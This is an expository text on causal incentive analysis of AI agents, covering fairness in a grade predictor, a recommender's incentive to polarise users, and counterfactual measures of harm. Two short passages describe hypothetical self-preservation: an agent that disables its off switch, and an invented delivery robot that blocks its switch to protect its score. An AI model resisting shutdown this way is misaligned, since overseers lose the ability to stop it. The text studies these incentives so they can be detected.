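Adding an applicant's race as an input would not improve the university's model, because the school is already an input, but race can still change the model's predictions. A policy *responds* to a variable if intervening on the variable would change the decision in some case. The variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it.

The graphical test starts by removing the information links from all nonrequisite observations, which gives the *minimal reduction* of the diagram. A response incentive on a variable is possible exactly when the reduced diagram has a directed path from that variable to the decision. The path race → high school → predicted grade remains, so a response incentive on race is possible. Gender's only arrow is removed, so there can be no response incentive on gender.

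To see whether race actually has a response incentive, suppose two racial groups are the same size, and 70% of one group and 30% of the other attend the stronger school. Every optimal policy predicts "good" for applicants from that school and "bad" for applicants from the other. At least 40% of applicants would have attended a different school, and so received a different prediction, if their race had been different. The share depends on the functions in the model and could be as high as 100%, but race has a response incentive either way.

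The table applies both graphical tests to every variable, with and without the school as an input.

| Variable | Value of information possible, school seen | Response incentive possible, school seen | Value of information possible, school hidden | Response incentive possible, school hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| High school | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Education | Yes | No | Yes | No |
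| Grade | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Gender | No | No | No | No |

### Fairness, and what hiding the school does

Response incentives are closely related to *counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute A if changing A would leave the probability of each decision the same for people with given observations and a given value of A:

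P(D_a′ = d | **pa**ᴰ, a) = P(D = d | **pa**ᴰ, a)

Here D_a′ is the decision the person would have received with the attribute a′ instead of a. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when that attribute has a response incentive. An earlier test by Kusner and colleagues checks only whether unfairness is possible, which requires a directed path from the attribute to the decision. Both race and gender have such a path, but the response incentive test identifies only race as an attribute for which accuracy may *require* unfairness.

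Not everyone would call every such effect unfair. Carey describes admissions at Berkeley, where women were rejected more often because they tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates. Silvia Chiappa has argued that the college did not cause this disparity unfairly, since applicants chose their departments freely, and that one should count only the effects of gender along other causal paths. The argument seems weaker for high schools, because children usually have less say over where they go to school.

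If the university hides the school from the model, the response incentive on race disappears. But the model also loses the school's value of information, so its accuracy falls to 0.6. With these numbers, it now predicts "good" for every applicant, which makes it useless for choosing between them.

Hiding the school could also make race useful to the model. Everitt and colleagues warn that the model will behave unfairly if it gains access to race, which in practice may happen through an input that correlates with it. Whether race helps the model predict grades depends on the numbers. With the 70% and 30% shares, the two groups' chances of a good grade are 0.68 and 0.52, so the best prediction is still "good" for everyone and knowing race doesn't improve accuracy. If the shares were 90% and 10%, the chances would be 0.76 and 0.44. An optimal model that knew race would then predict "bad" for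 everyone in the second group, and its accuracy would rise to 0.66.

By contrast, designers want a response incentive for a shutdown command. If the test rules one out, some optimal policy ignores the command. If there is one, the command changes what an optimal agent does in at least one case, but the agent may not obey. It could respond by disabling its off switch, for example.

### How to read the tests

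These graphical tests are *sound* and *complete* for diagrams with one decision. A test is sound if every incentive it rules out is absent from every model with that graph. It is complete if every incentive it does not rule out is present in at least one model with that graph. Improving on a sound and complete test therefore requires information beyond the graph.

A negative result means that some optimal policy ignores the variable, but others may not. Suppose the chance of a good grade at the weaker school were 0.5 instead of 0.4. Both predictions would then be equally accurate there, and a model that predicted "good" for the men and "bad" for the women would still be optimal. The test correctly finds no response incentive on gender, yet this model discriminates by gender. A badly trained model might also discriminate, since the test covers only optimal policies.

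A positive result means only that the incentive exists for some numerical values consistent with the graph. If the chances of a good grade were 0.8 and 0.6, the best prediction would be "good" for both schools. Accuracy would be 0.7 whether or not the predictor knew the school, so the school would have no value of information and race would have no response incentive, although the graph is unchanged. Carey notes that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows it, and that the graph does not show how strong the incentive is. Someone with plenty of experimental data may do better to measure unfairness directly.

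The same example shows why completeness was hard to prove. The grade depends on the school, but seeing the school does not improve the best prediction. A 1999 proof attempt by Nielsen and Jensen overlooked this possibility. For any requisite observation, Everitt and colleagues instead construct a model in which the agent must match a hidden random value and cannot do so reliably without that observation. Where the path contains colliders, they use the same method as in the example of the light and the two coins.

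### Several decisions in sequence

When an agent makes several decisions, an observation at one of them may matter only because of what happens at another. Suppose a greenhouse controller reads the temperature in the morning and leaves itself a note. In the afternoon it reads the note and the current temperature, then decides whether to open the vents. The plants' health depends only on the afternoon temperature and the vents. The note is therefore nonrequisite for the afternoon decision, and the link from the note to that decision can be removed. The note then has no effect on the plants' health, so the morning reading is nonrequisite too. Before the link is removed, the morning reading looks requisite, because it is evidence about the afternoon temperature and the note could affect the vents.

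The test for several decisions therefore removes nonrequisite links one at a time until none are left. The order of removal does not affect the result. Nilsson and Lauritzen proved in 2000 that every link the test removes is worthless. In *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022), van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt proved that the test is also complete, meaning that any remaining link from a chance node has positive value of information in some model.

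Their result covers *soluble* diagrams, in which the decisions can be ordered so that the best rule for each does not depend on the rules used for earlier ones. This is always true for an agent that remembers all its past decisions and observations, and for one that forgets only what is no longer useful.

The proof is difficult because a later decision may make it unnecessary to use an observation at an earlier one. For example, if an agent scores a point for reporting how a coin landed, and sees the coin at both decisions, it can ignore the coin at the first. Van Merwijk and colleagues solve this problem by adding a second task to the later decision. In a version of their construction, there are two hidden random binary digits, one labelled "heads" and one "tails". At the first decision, the agent picks a label. At the second, it sees the coin and the digit with that label, but not the other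 digit. It then reports a label and a digit, and earns one point if the digit is correct for the reported label and another if the reported label matches the coin. If the agent sees the coin at the first decision, it can always earn 2 points. Otherwise it picks the wrong label half the time and then has to guess a digit, so it can average at most 1.75.

They also apply the test to an AI system that repeatedly receives suggested actions from a human, and find that each suggestion can have positive value of information. This agrees with an earlier claim that such a system can learn about its reward from a person's orders. They added the test to PyCID, although the project's page lists a one-decision limit.

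Response incentives are harder to define in this setting, because whether one decision must respond to a variable can depend on the policies for the others. Carey shows that one can still rule them out by treating the other decisions as chance nodes and applying the single-decision test. If the test finds no possible response incentive, the decision has none under any optimal policy for the other decisions.

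### When the agent forgets

The 2022 result does not cover the value of remembering a past decision. Suppose an agent chooses heads or tails twice and scores a point if the choices match. The first choice is requisite for the second, but remembering it has no value because the agent can plan to choose heads both times.

Remembering an earlier choice can matter if that choice carries information. Suppose the agent sees the result of a coin flip only at the first decision. At the second, it must report the result but remembers only its first choice. It can use the first choice to record the result, so remembering that choice raises its expected utility by 0.5. This diagram is not soluble, because the best rule for the second decision depends on whether the first choice copied the result or reversed it.

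For diagrams like this, the strongest known test is Lee and Bareinboim's (2020). It is sound, but whether it is complete remains open. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024; also chapter 5 of Carey's thesis) proves that one of the test's requirements is necessary for a wide class of graphs. The theorem assumes that every decision can affect the utility and that every observation is requisite. It also assumes, roughly, that the other decisions and observations never d-separate the agent's choice of rule from the utility. Under these assumptions, every observation is material in some model.

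The test's other requirements may or may not be necessary. Carey and colleagues give examples of graphs where their method of constructing a model fails, which could eventually lead to a proof that the test is incomplete. If the test shows that a forgetful agent can ignore an observation, the designer can rely on that result. If the test does not show this and the theorem does not apply, the observation may still be worthless in every model with that graph.

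## Finding what an agent gains by influencing

An agent can gain from changing the world as well as from learning about it. The recommender has no information about its users when it chooses their posts, yet it gets more clicks by polarising them. Decision analysts have long used value of control to measure what someone would gain by changing a variable. This measure also covers variables the agent cannot change, so AI safety researchers have added a narrower concept, the instrumental control incentive.

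### Value of control

The value of control of a variable X is how much the agent's best expected utility would rise if it could also choose how X depends on its causes. It is positive if

max_π E_π[U] < max_π,g E_π[U_g]

Here U is total utility, π is a policy, and g is any new function for X that takes the same inputs as the old one.

If the recommender could set users' opinions directly, it would polarise everyone and then show neutral posts, which polarised users click on most. Expected clicks would rise from 0.40 to 0.55, so the value of control for opinion is 0.15.

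The diagram can also include a node for the user's original opinion, with an arrow to the later one. In this example, one user in ten arrives polarised, and anyone who arrives polarised stays that way. If the system could make every user arrive polarised, it would again get 0.55 clicks. The original opinion therefore also has a value of control of 0.15, even though no post can change what a user thought before seeing it.

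*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it could not cause this. Similarly, the university's grade predictor would become more accurate, rising from 0.7 to 0.8, if every applicant went to the stronger school, but it can only make predictions.

The graphical test uses the minimal reduction, which removes the links from observations the agent can ignore. Everitt and colleagues prove that a variable can have positive value of control exactly when the reduced diagram has a directed path from it to a utility. The path may go through the decision, because an agent can benefit from controlling what it sees. For example, the system that recommends calories would do better if it could make the step counter more accurate. Gender has no value of control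 for the grade predictor, because its only path to accuracy starts with a link that the reduction removes.

### The instrumental control incentive

An agent has reason to influence a variable only if changing it would affect the agent's utility and the agent's decision can change it. Carey and colleagues combine the two conditions in three steps:

1. U_x is the utility if something sets X to x.
2. X_d is the value that X would take if the agent chose d.
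3. U_X_d is the utility if the agent keeps its actual decision but X takes the value it would have had under d.

The third is a nested counterfactual. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, for every optimal policy π*, some alternative decision d gives

E_π*[U_X_d | **pa**ᴰ] ≠ E_π*[U | **pa**ᴰ]

where **pa**ᴰ is what the agent observes before deciding. The incentive can exist for some observations and not others. A recommender that saw users' ages might gain from influencing the opinions of young users only.

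The recommender sees nothing, so one calculation is enough. Its optimal policy is to show polarising posts, which earn 0.40 expected clicks. Keep those posts, but give users the opinions that neutral posts would have produced, so that only one in ten is polarised:

0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.275

The two figures differ, so there is an instrumental control incentive on opinion. The effect of polarising posts on opinion gains the system 0.125 clicks. Without that effect, they would get 0.05 fewer clicks than neutral posts, which get 0.325. The system therefore prefers polarising posts only because of their effect on opinion.

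The table compares this measure with value of control.

| Variable | Clicks gained if the system could set it directly | Clicks lost if it were as under neutral posts |
|---|---|---|
| Original opinion | 0.15 | 0 |
| Opinion after the posts | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| Clicks | 0.60 | 0.075 |

An instrumental control incentive on clicks is what the designers intended, since the system is supposed to earn clicks.

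### The path test

A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility. If no path leads from the decision to X, choosing differently would leave X unchanged, and if no path leads from X to a utility, changing X would leave the utility unchanged. In either case, the two sides of the definition are equal whatever the probabilities and utility values, so there is no incentive.

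To prove the converse, Everitt and colleagues construct a model for any diagram that has such a path. The agent chooses 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and the utility equals the value of the last variable before it. The agent chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0, the utility would be 0.

In the recommender's diagram, the later opinion and clicks pass the test, but the original opinion does not. Carey and colleagues also apply the test to a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well in an exam. Attendance passes because the lecturer's decision affects it and it affects the exam results. Student illness also affects the results, but it fails the test because the lecturer cannot influence it.

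When an agent makes several decisions, its incentive at one may depend on the others. Carey gives the example of a combination lock whose code is 9, 9. If the agent's first digit is 9, it gains by controlling the second, but if the first is 8, the second makes no difference. The method for ruling out response incentives when there are several decisions also works for these incentives.

### Side effects and impact incentives

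Suppose that users click on 30% of neutral posts and 40% of polarising ones, whatever their opinions. Polarising posts still raise the share of polarised users from 10% to 60%, and showing them is still the best policy. But the diagram now has no arrow from opinion to clicks, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on opinion, and the harm is a side effect that does not increase clicks.

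Carey and his co-authors introduce *impact incentives* to cover such cases as well. The definition requires a baseline policy π′, a measure of distance δ and a threshold c. There is an impact incentive on X if every optimal policy π, for at least some settings ε of the background factors, gives

δ(X^π(ε), X^π′(ε)) > c

In words, every optimal policy sometimes moves X more than c away from where the baseline policy would have left it. The definition printed in Carey's thesis covers only variables that the decision cannot affect, but this must be a mistake, because the theorem that follows requires variables that the decision can affect.

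For the recommender, let the baseline be neutral posts, the distance be 1 if the user's opinion differs and 0 otherwise, and the threshold be one half. Polarising posts change the opinions of half the users, those in kinds 2 to 6. For them the distance is 1, which is above the threshold, so there is an impact incentive on opinion.

The graphical test for an impact incentive on X is whether X and some utility are both descendants of the decision. X need not affect the utility. The decision must affect some utility because otherwise every policy, including the baseline, would be optimal, and an optimal agent would not need to change anything.

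Defining the agent too narrowly can hide an incentive, as in the actor-critic system, but the impact test sometimes avoids this problem. Carey considers a similar system and treats only the part that picks the action as the agent, which is scored on the estimated reward. The path test then misses the agent's influence on the next state of the environment, because that influence is now a side effect. The impact test still detects it, because the action affects both the next state and the score.

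An impact incentive can exist whether the change is good or bad. A recommender that introduces people to new hobbies also changes them, compared with showing them neutral posts. The incentive also depends on the baseline. If the baseline were polarising posts, the recommender would have no impact incentive on opinion.

The definition also compares what would happen to the same user under two policies, but nobody can observe both outcomes. Carey suggests comparing the distributions of outcomes instead, which an experiment can measure. For the recommender, this means comparing the 10% of users who end up polarised after neutral posts with the 60% who do after polarising posts. This loses information about individual users, because the distribution would not change if a policy polarised some users and made equally many others moderate.

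An agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable without benefiting from its effect on that variable. The definition requires only that the two expected utilities differ, so the effect may make the agent worse off. Suppose moderate users click on 50% of the polarising posts they see and 30% of the neutral ones, while polarised users click on 40% and 20%. Polarising posts then get 0.44 expected clicks and neutral ones 0.29, so the system shows polarising posts. Those posts would get 0.49 if opinions stayed as they are under neutral posts. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on opinion, even though it would do better if its posts polarised nobody. Determining whether an agent intends an effect requires a stricter definition.

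### Presence and strength

The main objection to these tests is that they show whether an incentive can exist but don't measure how strong it is. Suppose the company adds nodes for the user's mood, sleep, friendships and time spent online. The posts probably affect all of these a little, and all of them probably affect clicks. The path test flags any variable through which the decision affects the utility, however weakly, so it flags all four and doesn't show the company which matter most.

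Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and call their reliance on structure "both a strength and a weakness". They reply that the tests allow formal conclusions about a system's incentives even when nobody knows the numbers, and that designers often know the structure because much of it follows from how they built the agent and its objective.

The reply is convincing when the test finds no path, because then no choice of numbers can produce the incentive, but it is less helpful when there is a path. The table shows what happens to the recommender if polarising posts polarise users less and everything else stays the same.

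| Users polarised after polarising posts | Expected clicks, polarising posts | Expected clicks, neutral posts | Best choice | Change in clicks if opinions were as under the other posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.400 | 0.325 | Polarising | −0.125 |
| 40% | 0.350 | 0.325 | Polarising | −0.075 |
| 20% | 0.300 | 0.325 | Neutral | +0.025 |
| 10% | 0.275 | 0.325 | Neutral | 0 |

The graph is the same in every row. The optimal choice switches to neutral posts between the second row and the third, but the instrumental control incentive on opinion disappears only in the last row. In the third row, the system would still gain 0.025 clicks if it could show users neutral posts and polarise them as much as polarising posts do. But it can only polarise them by showing posts that get fewer clicks, and this loses more clicks than the polarisation adds. So even when we calculate that the incentive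 exists, we can't conclude that an optimal agent will act on it.

In the third row, if the baseline is neutral posts, the optimal policy is the baseline itself, so opinion has an instrumental control incentive but no impact incentive. This is an exception to Carey's claim that impact incentives apply wherever instrumental control incentives do, although the claim is true of the graphical tests.

Measuring strength from data raises a further problem. The figure of 0.275 assumes that users whom neutral posts leave moderate would click on a quarter of polarising posts. That rate comes from users who stay moderate even after polarising posts, kinds 7 to 10. The users in kinds 2 to 6 are never moderate after seeing such posts, so the logs do not show what they would do. If they would click 35% of the time, the total would be

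0.4 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.325

and the effect on opinion would be worth only 0.075 clicks. The structural causal influence model rules this out by assuming that the background factors behind opinions and clicks are independent. That would be wrong if, for example, easily persuaded people also click more. Carey concludes that estimating the strength of these incentives from realistic data requires either independence assumptions of this kind or new definitions that are easier to test.

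Even a finding of no incentive can mislead when one variable is a proxy for another. Suppose that outrage drives clicks and opinion does not, but the posts that cause outrage also polarise people. The path test finds no incentive on opinion, yet the system shows the same posts as it would if it gained from polarising its users. The impact test would flag opinion here. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on a variable means little in practice when such proxies exist.

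Carey recommends that future work start from a particular safety problem, such as keeping a system under human control, and use incentive concepts where they help. Researchers would then have to address questions of degree that the graphs do not resolve.

### Resources and self-preservation

In 2008, before this formalism existed, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would try to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because these things help with almost any goal. Researchers call these shared aims convergent instrumental goals. Carey notes that nobody had formally defined the term, and proposes treating such goals as instrumental control incentives on variables like the system's survival or its computing power. He treats several other worries the same way, including systems that make self-fulfilling predictions and systems that alter the data they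 will be tested on.

In an invented example, a delivery robot earns 1 point for completing its delivery. There is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. The robot can prevent this by blocking the switch, but it loses 0.05 points for doing so. Its expected score is 0.95 if it blocks the switch and 0.90 if it doesn't. If it blocked the switch but still faced the 10% risk of shutdown, its expected score would be 0.85. The effect of blocking on its survival is therefore worth 0.10 points, the difference between 0.95 and 0.85, so the robot has an instrumental control incentive on survival.

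The calculation would be the same if the robot were mapping a building or cleaning a floor instead of making a delivery, provided that it had to keep running to finish. This supports the idea that very different objectives can create the same incentive. The robot would not have this incentive if its score were settled before anyone could switch it off, because there would be no path from survival to utility.

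The older claim is also about what agents will do, which depends on what they lose by acting. If blocking the switch lost the robot 0.20 points, it would score higher by leaving the switch alone, although the incentive on survival would remain. The claim also covers most goals, whereas the path test shows only that an incentive exists for some choice of numbers. Fully supporting the claim would require specifying a range of objectives and environments and counting how many make the gain from survival or extra resources larger than the loss from securing it.

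## Measuring the harm a decision causes

Impact incentives cover good changes as well as bad ones. To quantify harm, a modeller must define it and decide whose welfare counts and what to compare the decision with. A storm can harm people, so harm in this sense requires neither intention nor blame.

### Whose welfare counts

The agent's own utility cannot measure harm, because the recommender gets one point for a click whether or not the user is better off. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) therefore gives the affected person a separate utility function. The agent may have a different objective and no information about what this person wants.

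For the recommender, let a user's welfare be 1 if they end up moderate and 0 if they end up polarised. This crude measure ignores people who are glad to have changed their minds and anyone else a polarised user affects.

The modeller need not always use the preferences of the person affected by the decision. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) suggest that when a parent refuses a child ice cream, one might judge whether the refusal does harm by the parent's view of what is good for the child.

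### Counterfactual harm

Richens and his co-authors start from what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. In place of "without it" they put a default action, ā, which serves as the baseline. Suppose the agent took action a in circumstances x, and outcome y followed. The harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

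where U is the person's utility and the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action could have had. For each of these, the formula takes the amount by which the person would have been better off, or zero if they would not have been. It then weights this amount by the probability of y*, given what actually happened. The formula for benefit is the same with the two utilities swapped. Averaging over the outcomes that a might have gives the expected harm, which an agent can calculate before it acts.

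*Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* notes that an ordinary influence diagram is not enough to calculate the probability in the formula, because that probability is counterfactual.

The main example compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% survive. With no treatment as the baseline, treatment 1 harms nobody, but treatment 2 harms the patients it kills who would otherwise have recovered. If treatment 2 is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered and those who would not, it harms 10% of all patients (0.2 × 0.5). Richens and colleagues state that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, though they cite no survey of doctors.

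The 10% figure cannot be calculated from the survival rates alone, because it also depends on which patients have the fatal reaction. Treatment 2 would harm nobody if the reaction occurred only in patients who would have died anyway, but it would harm 20% of patients if the reaction occurred only in those who would have recovered.

Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the baseline. This gain is 0.30 for both treatments (0.30 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.40 − 0.10 for treatment 2). An agent that maximises the patient's expected utility is indifferent between them because it accepts any harm that an equal benefit offsets.

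### Harm in the recommender

In the baseline, where users see neutral posts, 90% end up moderate, compared with 40% when they see polarising posts. Polarising posts harm the users who end up polarised but would have stayed moderate after seeing neutral ones. If h is the share of users harmed, the shares of the other groups can be calculated from h and these percentages.

| | Polarised after polarising posts | Moderate after polarising posts | Total |
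|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate after neutral posts | h | 0.9 − h | 0.9 |
| Polarised after neutral posts | 0.6 − h | h − 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

No share can be negative, so the bottom row of shares requires h to be at least 0.5 and at most 0.6. h is exactly 0.5 if polarising posts never make anyone moderate, as in the original version of the model, where neutral posts polarise only kind 1. It is 0.6 in the alternative version, where neutral posts polarise kind 10 instead and polarising posts would have left those users moderate.

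Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, derive bounds like these for any outcome with two values. If a share q of people do well under the baseline and a share p do well under the action, the probability of harm lies between max{0, q − p} and min{q, 1 − p}.

Information about users can narrow the interval. Suppose one user in five is new to the site. Neutral posts polarise half of the new users, and polarising posts polarise all of them. Among the other users, neutral posts polarise nobody and polarising posts polarise half. These figures give the same totals as before, but now nobody whom neutral posts would polarise could be moderate after seeing polarising posts, because polarising posts polarise all the new users and neutral posts polarise none of the others. The probability of harm is therefore exactly 0.5. Dawid and Senn point out that an exact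 value requires the outcome of at least one option to be certain in every group, which is unusual.

### Penalising harm

To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty from the person's utility:

V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ h(a, x, y)

λ is the agent's harm aversion. An agent that maximises the expected value of V accepts an extra unit of expected harm only in return for at least 1 + λ extra units of expected benefit. If λ is positive, the agent never chooses an action when another gives the person at least as much expected utility with less expected harm.

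The recommender scores clicks and welfare separately, so here the penalty is subtracted from clicks instead of the user's utility. If λ is 0.15, harming one user lowers the system's score as much as losing 0.15 clicks. Neutral posts still score 0.325, and polarising posts score 0.400 − λh. The system switches to neutral posts once λ exceeds 0.075 ÷ h, which is 0.15 if h is 0.5 and 0.125 if h is 0.6. At a λ of 0.14, the right choice depends on whether polarising posts ever make anyone moderate, and no experiment comparing the two kinds of post can determine that. A cautious company could use the upper bound of 0.6 for h, so that it never underestimates the harm.

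Penalising harm is different from penalising risk. Suppose Alice has $80 in the stock market and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply her investment by any factor up to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80.

- An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the investment by 20, along with any losses.
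- An assistant that penalises variance never makes the clever trade, because the trade leaves the variance as it was. With a weak penalty it changes the size of the investment, and with a strong one it cancels.
- An assistant that penalises harm, compared with leaving the investment alone, multiplies it by 20 if λ is below about 12 and makes the clever trade otherwise.

### The drug-dose study

Richens and his co-authors also used the penalty to choose a dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a statistical model that other researchers had fitted to pooled data from randomised trials. It predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose, and allows the strength of the response to vary. They measured welfare as the improvement in symptoms and used a dose of zero as the baseline.

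Without a penalty, the best dose was 19.3 mg a day. With the penalty λ set to 100, it fell to 17.3 mg. Near the best dose, harm rises steeply with the dose while the average improvement hardly changes, so Richens and colleagues found that a slightly lower dose could halve the expected harm while reducing the improvement by 0.2%. An even lower dose cut harm by 90% and reduced the improvement by 2%.

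These are large percentages of a very small quantity. With the model's parameters, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an expected improvement of about 10 points, which is why λ has to be so large to make much difference. The measure also leaves out side effects, which are often the main reason to lower a dose. The calculation assumes that the part of a patient's outcome unrelated to the drug would be the same at every dose, which no trial can check. The study shows how to do the calculation on a realistic model, but no patients received the doses it recommends.

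### Objectives that look only at outcomes

Most machine learning systems optimise what Richens and his co-authors call a *factual* objective, one that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the actual outcome. They prove that for any factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the objective favour an action that does more harm than another for no gain in expected utility. This holds even if the agent retrains after the change. The theorem assumes that there are at least two actions besides the default, and that the best outcome of each action is better than the worst outcome of any other.

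Suppose drugs A and B each save 80% of patients, and half of patients would recover without treatment. In one possible world, A fails only patients who would have died anyway, while B kills only patients who would have recovered. A then harms nobody and B harms 20% of patients. In another world, the drugs' effects are swapped. The outcome statistics are the same in both worlds, so a factual objective ranks the drugs the same way in both. Whichever drug it ranks higher harms 20% of patients in one of the worlds.

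The theorem does not apply to objectives that reward the agent only for taking the default action. These objectives never lead to needless harm, because the default action has zero harm by definition. The proof excludes them by restricting the agent's choice to the other actions.

Avoiding harm is still difficult for an agent that reasons about counterfactuals, because it has to know which world it is in, and outcome data can't determine that. The agent needs a causal model that is right about more than the outcomes, or it has to settle for an upper bound on harm. The theorem doesn't establish how often harmful changes of this kind occur in practice.

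### Choosing the baseline

Changing the baseline can reverse which decision counts as harmful. If a company has always shown polarising posts and treats them as the default, those posts count as harming nobody. Switching to neutral posts would then count as harming any users who become polarised after neutral posts but would have been moderate after polarising ones, which could be up to 10% of users.

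Richens and colleagues leave the choice of baseline to the modeller. They suggest comparing a medicine with a placebo, and a negligent medical decision with standard clinical practice. The same act can be harmful compared with one baseline and harmless compared with another, so a figure for harm is hard to interpret unless the baseline is stated.

The choice of baseline also handles the omission problem. Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs, then keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so a simple counterfactual account implies that Batman harmed him, though Batman seems only to have failed to benefit him. If the baseline is that Batman keeps the clubs, the harm is zero. If Robin had already paid for them, the natural baseline would be handing them over, and keeping them would be harmful.

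For an AI system, the equivalent question is what the system owes its users. A health app that fails to mention an early sign of disease harms the user if the baseline is an app that mentions it, but not if the baseline is having no app. The formula does not determine which baseline is right.

### Default utility and actual causation

Beckers and his co-authors propose a rival account. They compare the outcome with a default *utility*, d, which is a level of welfare instead of an action. An action x harms someone if two conditions hold:

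- the person's utility from the actual outcome is below d;
- for some alternative action x′, doing x rather than x′ caused this outcome rather than a better one.

This account handles the golf clubs in much the same way, by setting d at Robin's utility without them. Beckers and colleagues use tipping to show that the same action, with the same effects, can be harmful under one default and not under another. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

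The two accounts differ more over causation. The basic formula from Richens and his co-authors uses what would have happened under the default action. The rival account uses *actual causation*, as Halpern defines it. To test whether x caused an outcome, one may switch from x to x′ while holding some other variables at their actual values. If the outcome then changes, x was a cause.

This matters in cases of *preemption*, where a second cause would have produced the same result. The philosopher Ben Bradley imagines that Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. The heart attack seems to have harmed him, yet he would have been no better off without it, because the cannonball would have killed him. Under actual causation, one can hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. He would then have survived without the heart attack, so the heart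 attack caused his death and harmed him.

Preemption could easily arise with AI systems. Suppose two recommenders compete for the same user, and either would have polarised the user if the other had not. If the first one polarises the user, it does no harm by the basic formula, because the user would have been polarised even if it had shown neutral posts. The same would apply to the second if it had acted first. Under actual causation, whichever recommender polarised the user harmed them.

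For such cases, Richens and colleagues have another version of their formula that counts an action's effects only along chosen causal paths. In the recommender example, the modeller would leave out the path by which one system's inaction lets the other act. Beckers and colleagues object that the theory gives no rule for choosing paths, so the modeller can adjust the choice until the answer looks right.

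### The autonomous car

The main example in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* is a self-driving car that comes upon a stationary car on a motorway. The manufacturer allows the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take control, but the crash is only 8 seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence. Bob is mildly injured, but his injuries would have been much worse if the car had done nothing. Let his utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after hitting the other car.

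With a default utility of 1, the car harmed Bob, because he would have been unhurt if it had not steered into the fence, holding fixed the fact that he did not hit the stationary car. But the manufacturer can reply that doing nothing would have left him worse off. Beckers and colleagues accommodate this reply with a narrower notion, *strict harm*, which also requires that the alternative would not in fact have led to a worse outcome, so the car did not strictly harm Bob.

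Bob claims that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved around the obstacle in time. If he is right, alerting him was a third option that would have left him unhurt, and the car strictly harmed him by not alerting him. The definition makes clear that the dispute is over which options the car had, but it can't settle who is right.

Under the formula of Richens and his co-authors, the same dispute is about which baseline to use. Steering into the fence did no harm and brought a benefit of 0.5 compared with doing nothing, but it did harm of 0.5 compared with alerting a driver as skilled as Bob claims to be.

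### Two measures compared

A second paper by the same three authors, *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), turns their definition into a number. If doing x rather than x′ caused outcome o rather than o′, the harm relative to that alternative is

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

where u is the person's utility. The harm of the action is the largest such value over all the alternatives. The minimum matters when the default is out of reach. Suppose a waiter could expect a $20 tip, but the customer has only $5 in cash and leaves $1. The harm is the utility of the missing $4, not of the missing $19.

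For the car, this gives min(1, 1) − 0.5, or 0.5. For the two treatments, the measures give different results. In the table, the default utility is that of being cured, and the treatments' effects and natural recovery are assumed to be independent. The last figure for untreated patients comes from applying the same method to them.

| | Survival | Patients harmed, compared with no treatment | Patients harmed, compared with every alternative |
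|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |

By this measure, treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, because 20% die after receiving it and treatment 2 would have saved four fifths of them. Treatment 2 harms every patient it kills, including those the disease would have killed anyway. Treatment 1 is less harmful by both measures, but the measures differ on whether doing nothing causes harm. Beckers and colleagues argue that a measure must be wrong if it implies that a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody.

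Richens and his co-authors can answer that finding zero harm relative to a baseline does not imply that the baseline is harmless. Medical studies also usually report the harm of a drug relative to a placebo or no treatment. Few doctors would say that a less effective drug harms everyone whom a more effective one would have saved.

Richens and colleagues also object that the rival definition counts some harmless decisions as harmful. In one of their cases, a soldier is drowning and an officer decides not to rescue him. An enemy sniper then shoots the soldier. If the officer had attempted the rescue, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead, so he would have died either way. But under the rival definition, one may hold fixed the fact that the second sniper did not fire. The soldier would then have survived a rescue, so the officer's decision counts as causing his death and harming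 him. It also counts as harm under the narrower notion of strict harm, because the rescue would not have led to anything worse than death.

Like the cannonball case, this one involves holding a second threat at its actual value, but here the result looks wrong. Neither account seems to fit every intuition without some judgement by the modeller, who has to choose the causal paths in one and the default utility and variables in the other.

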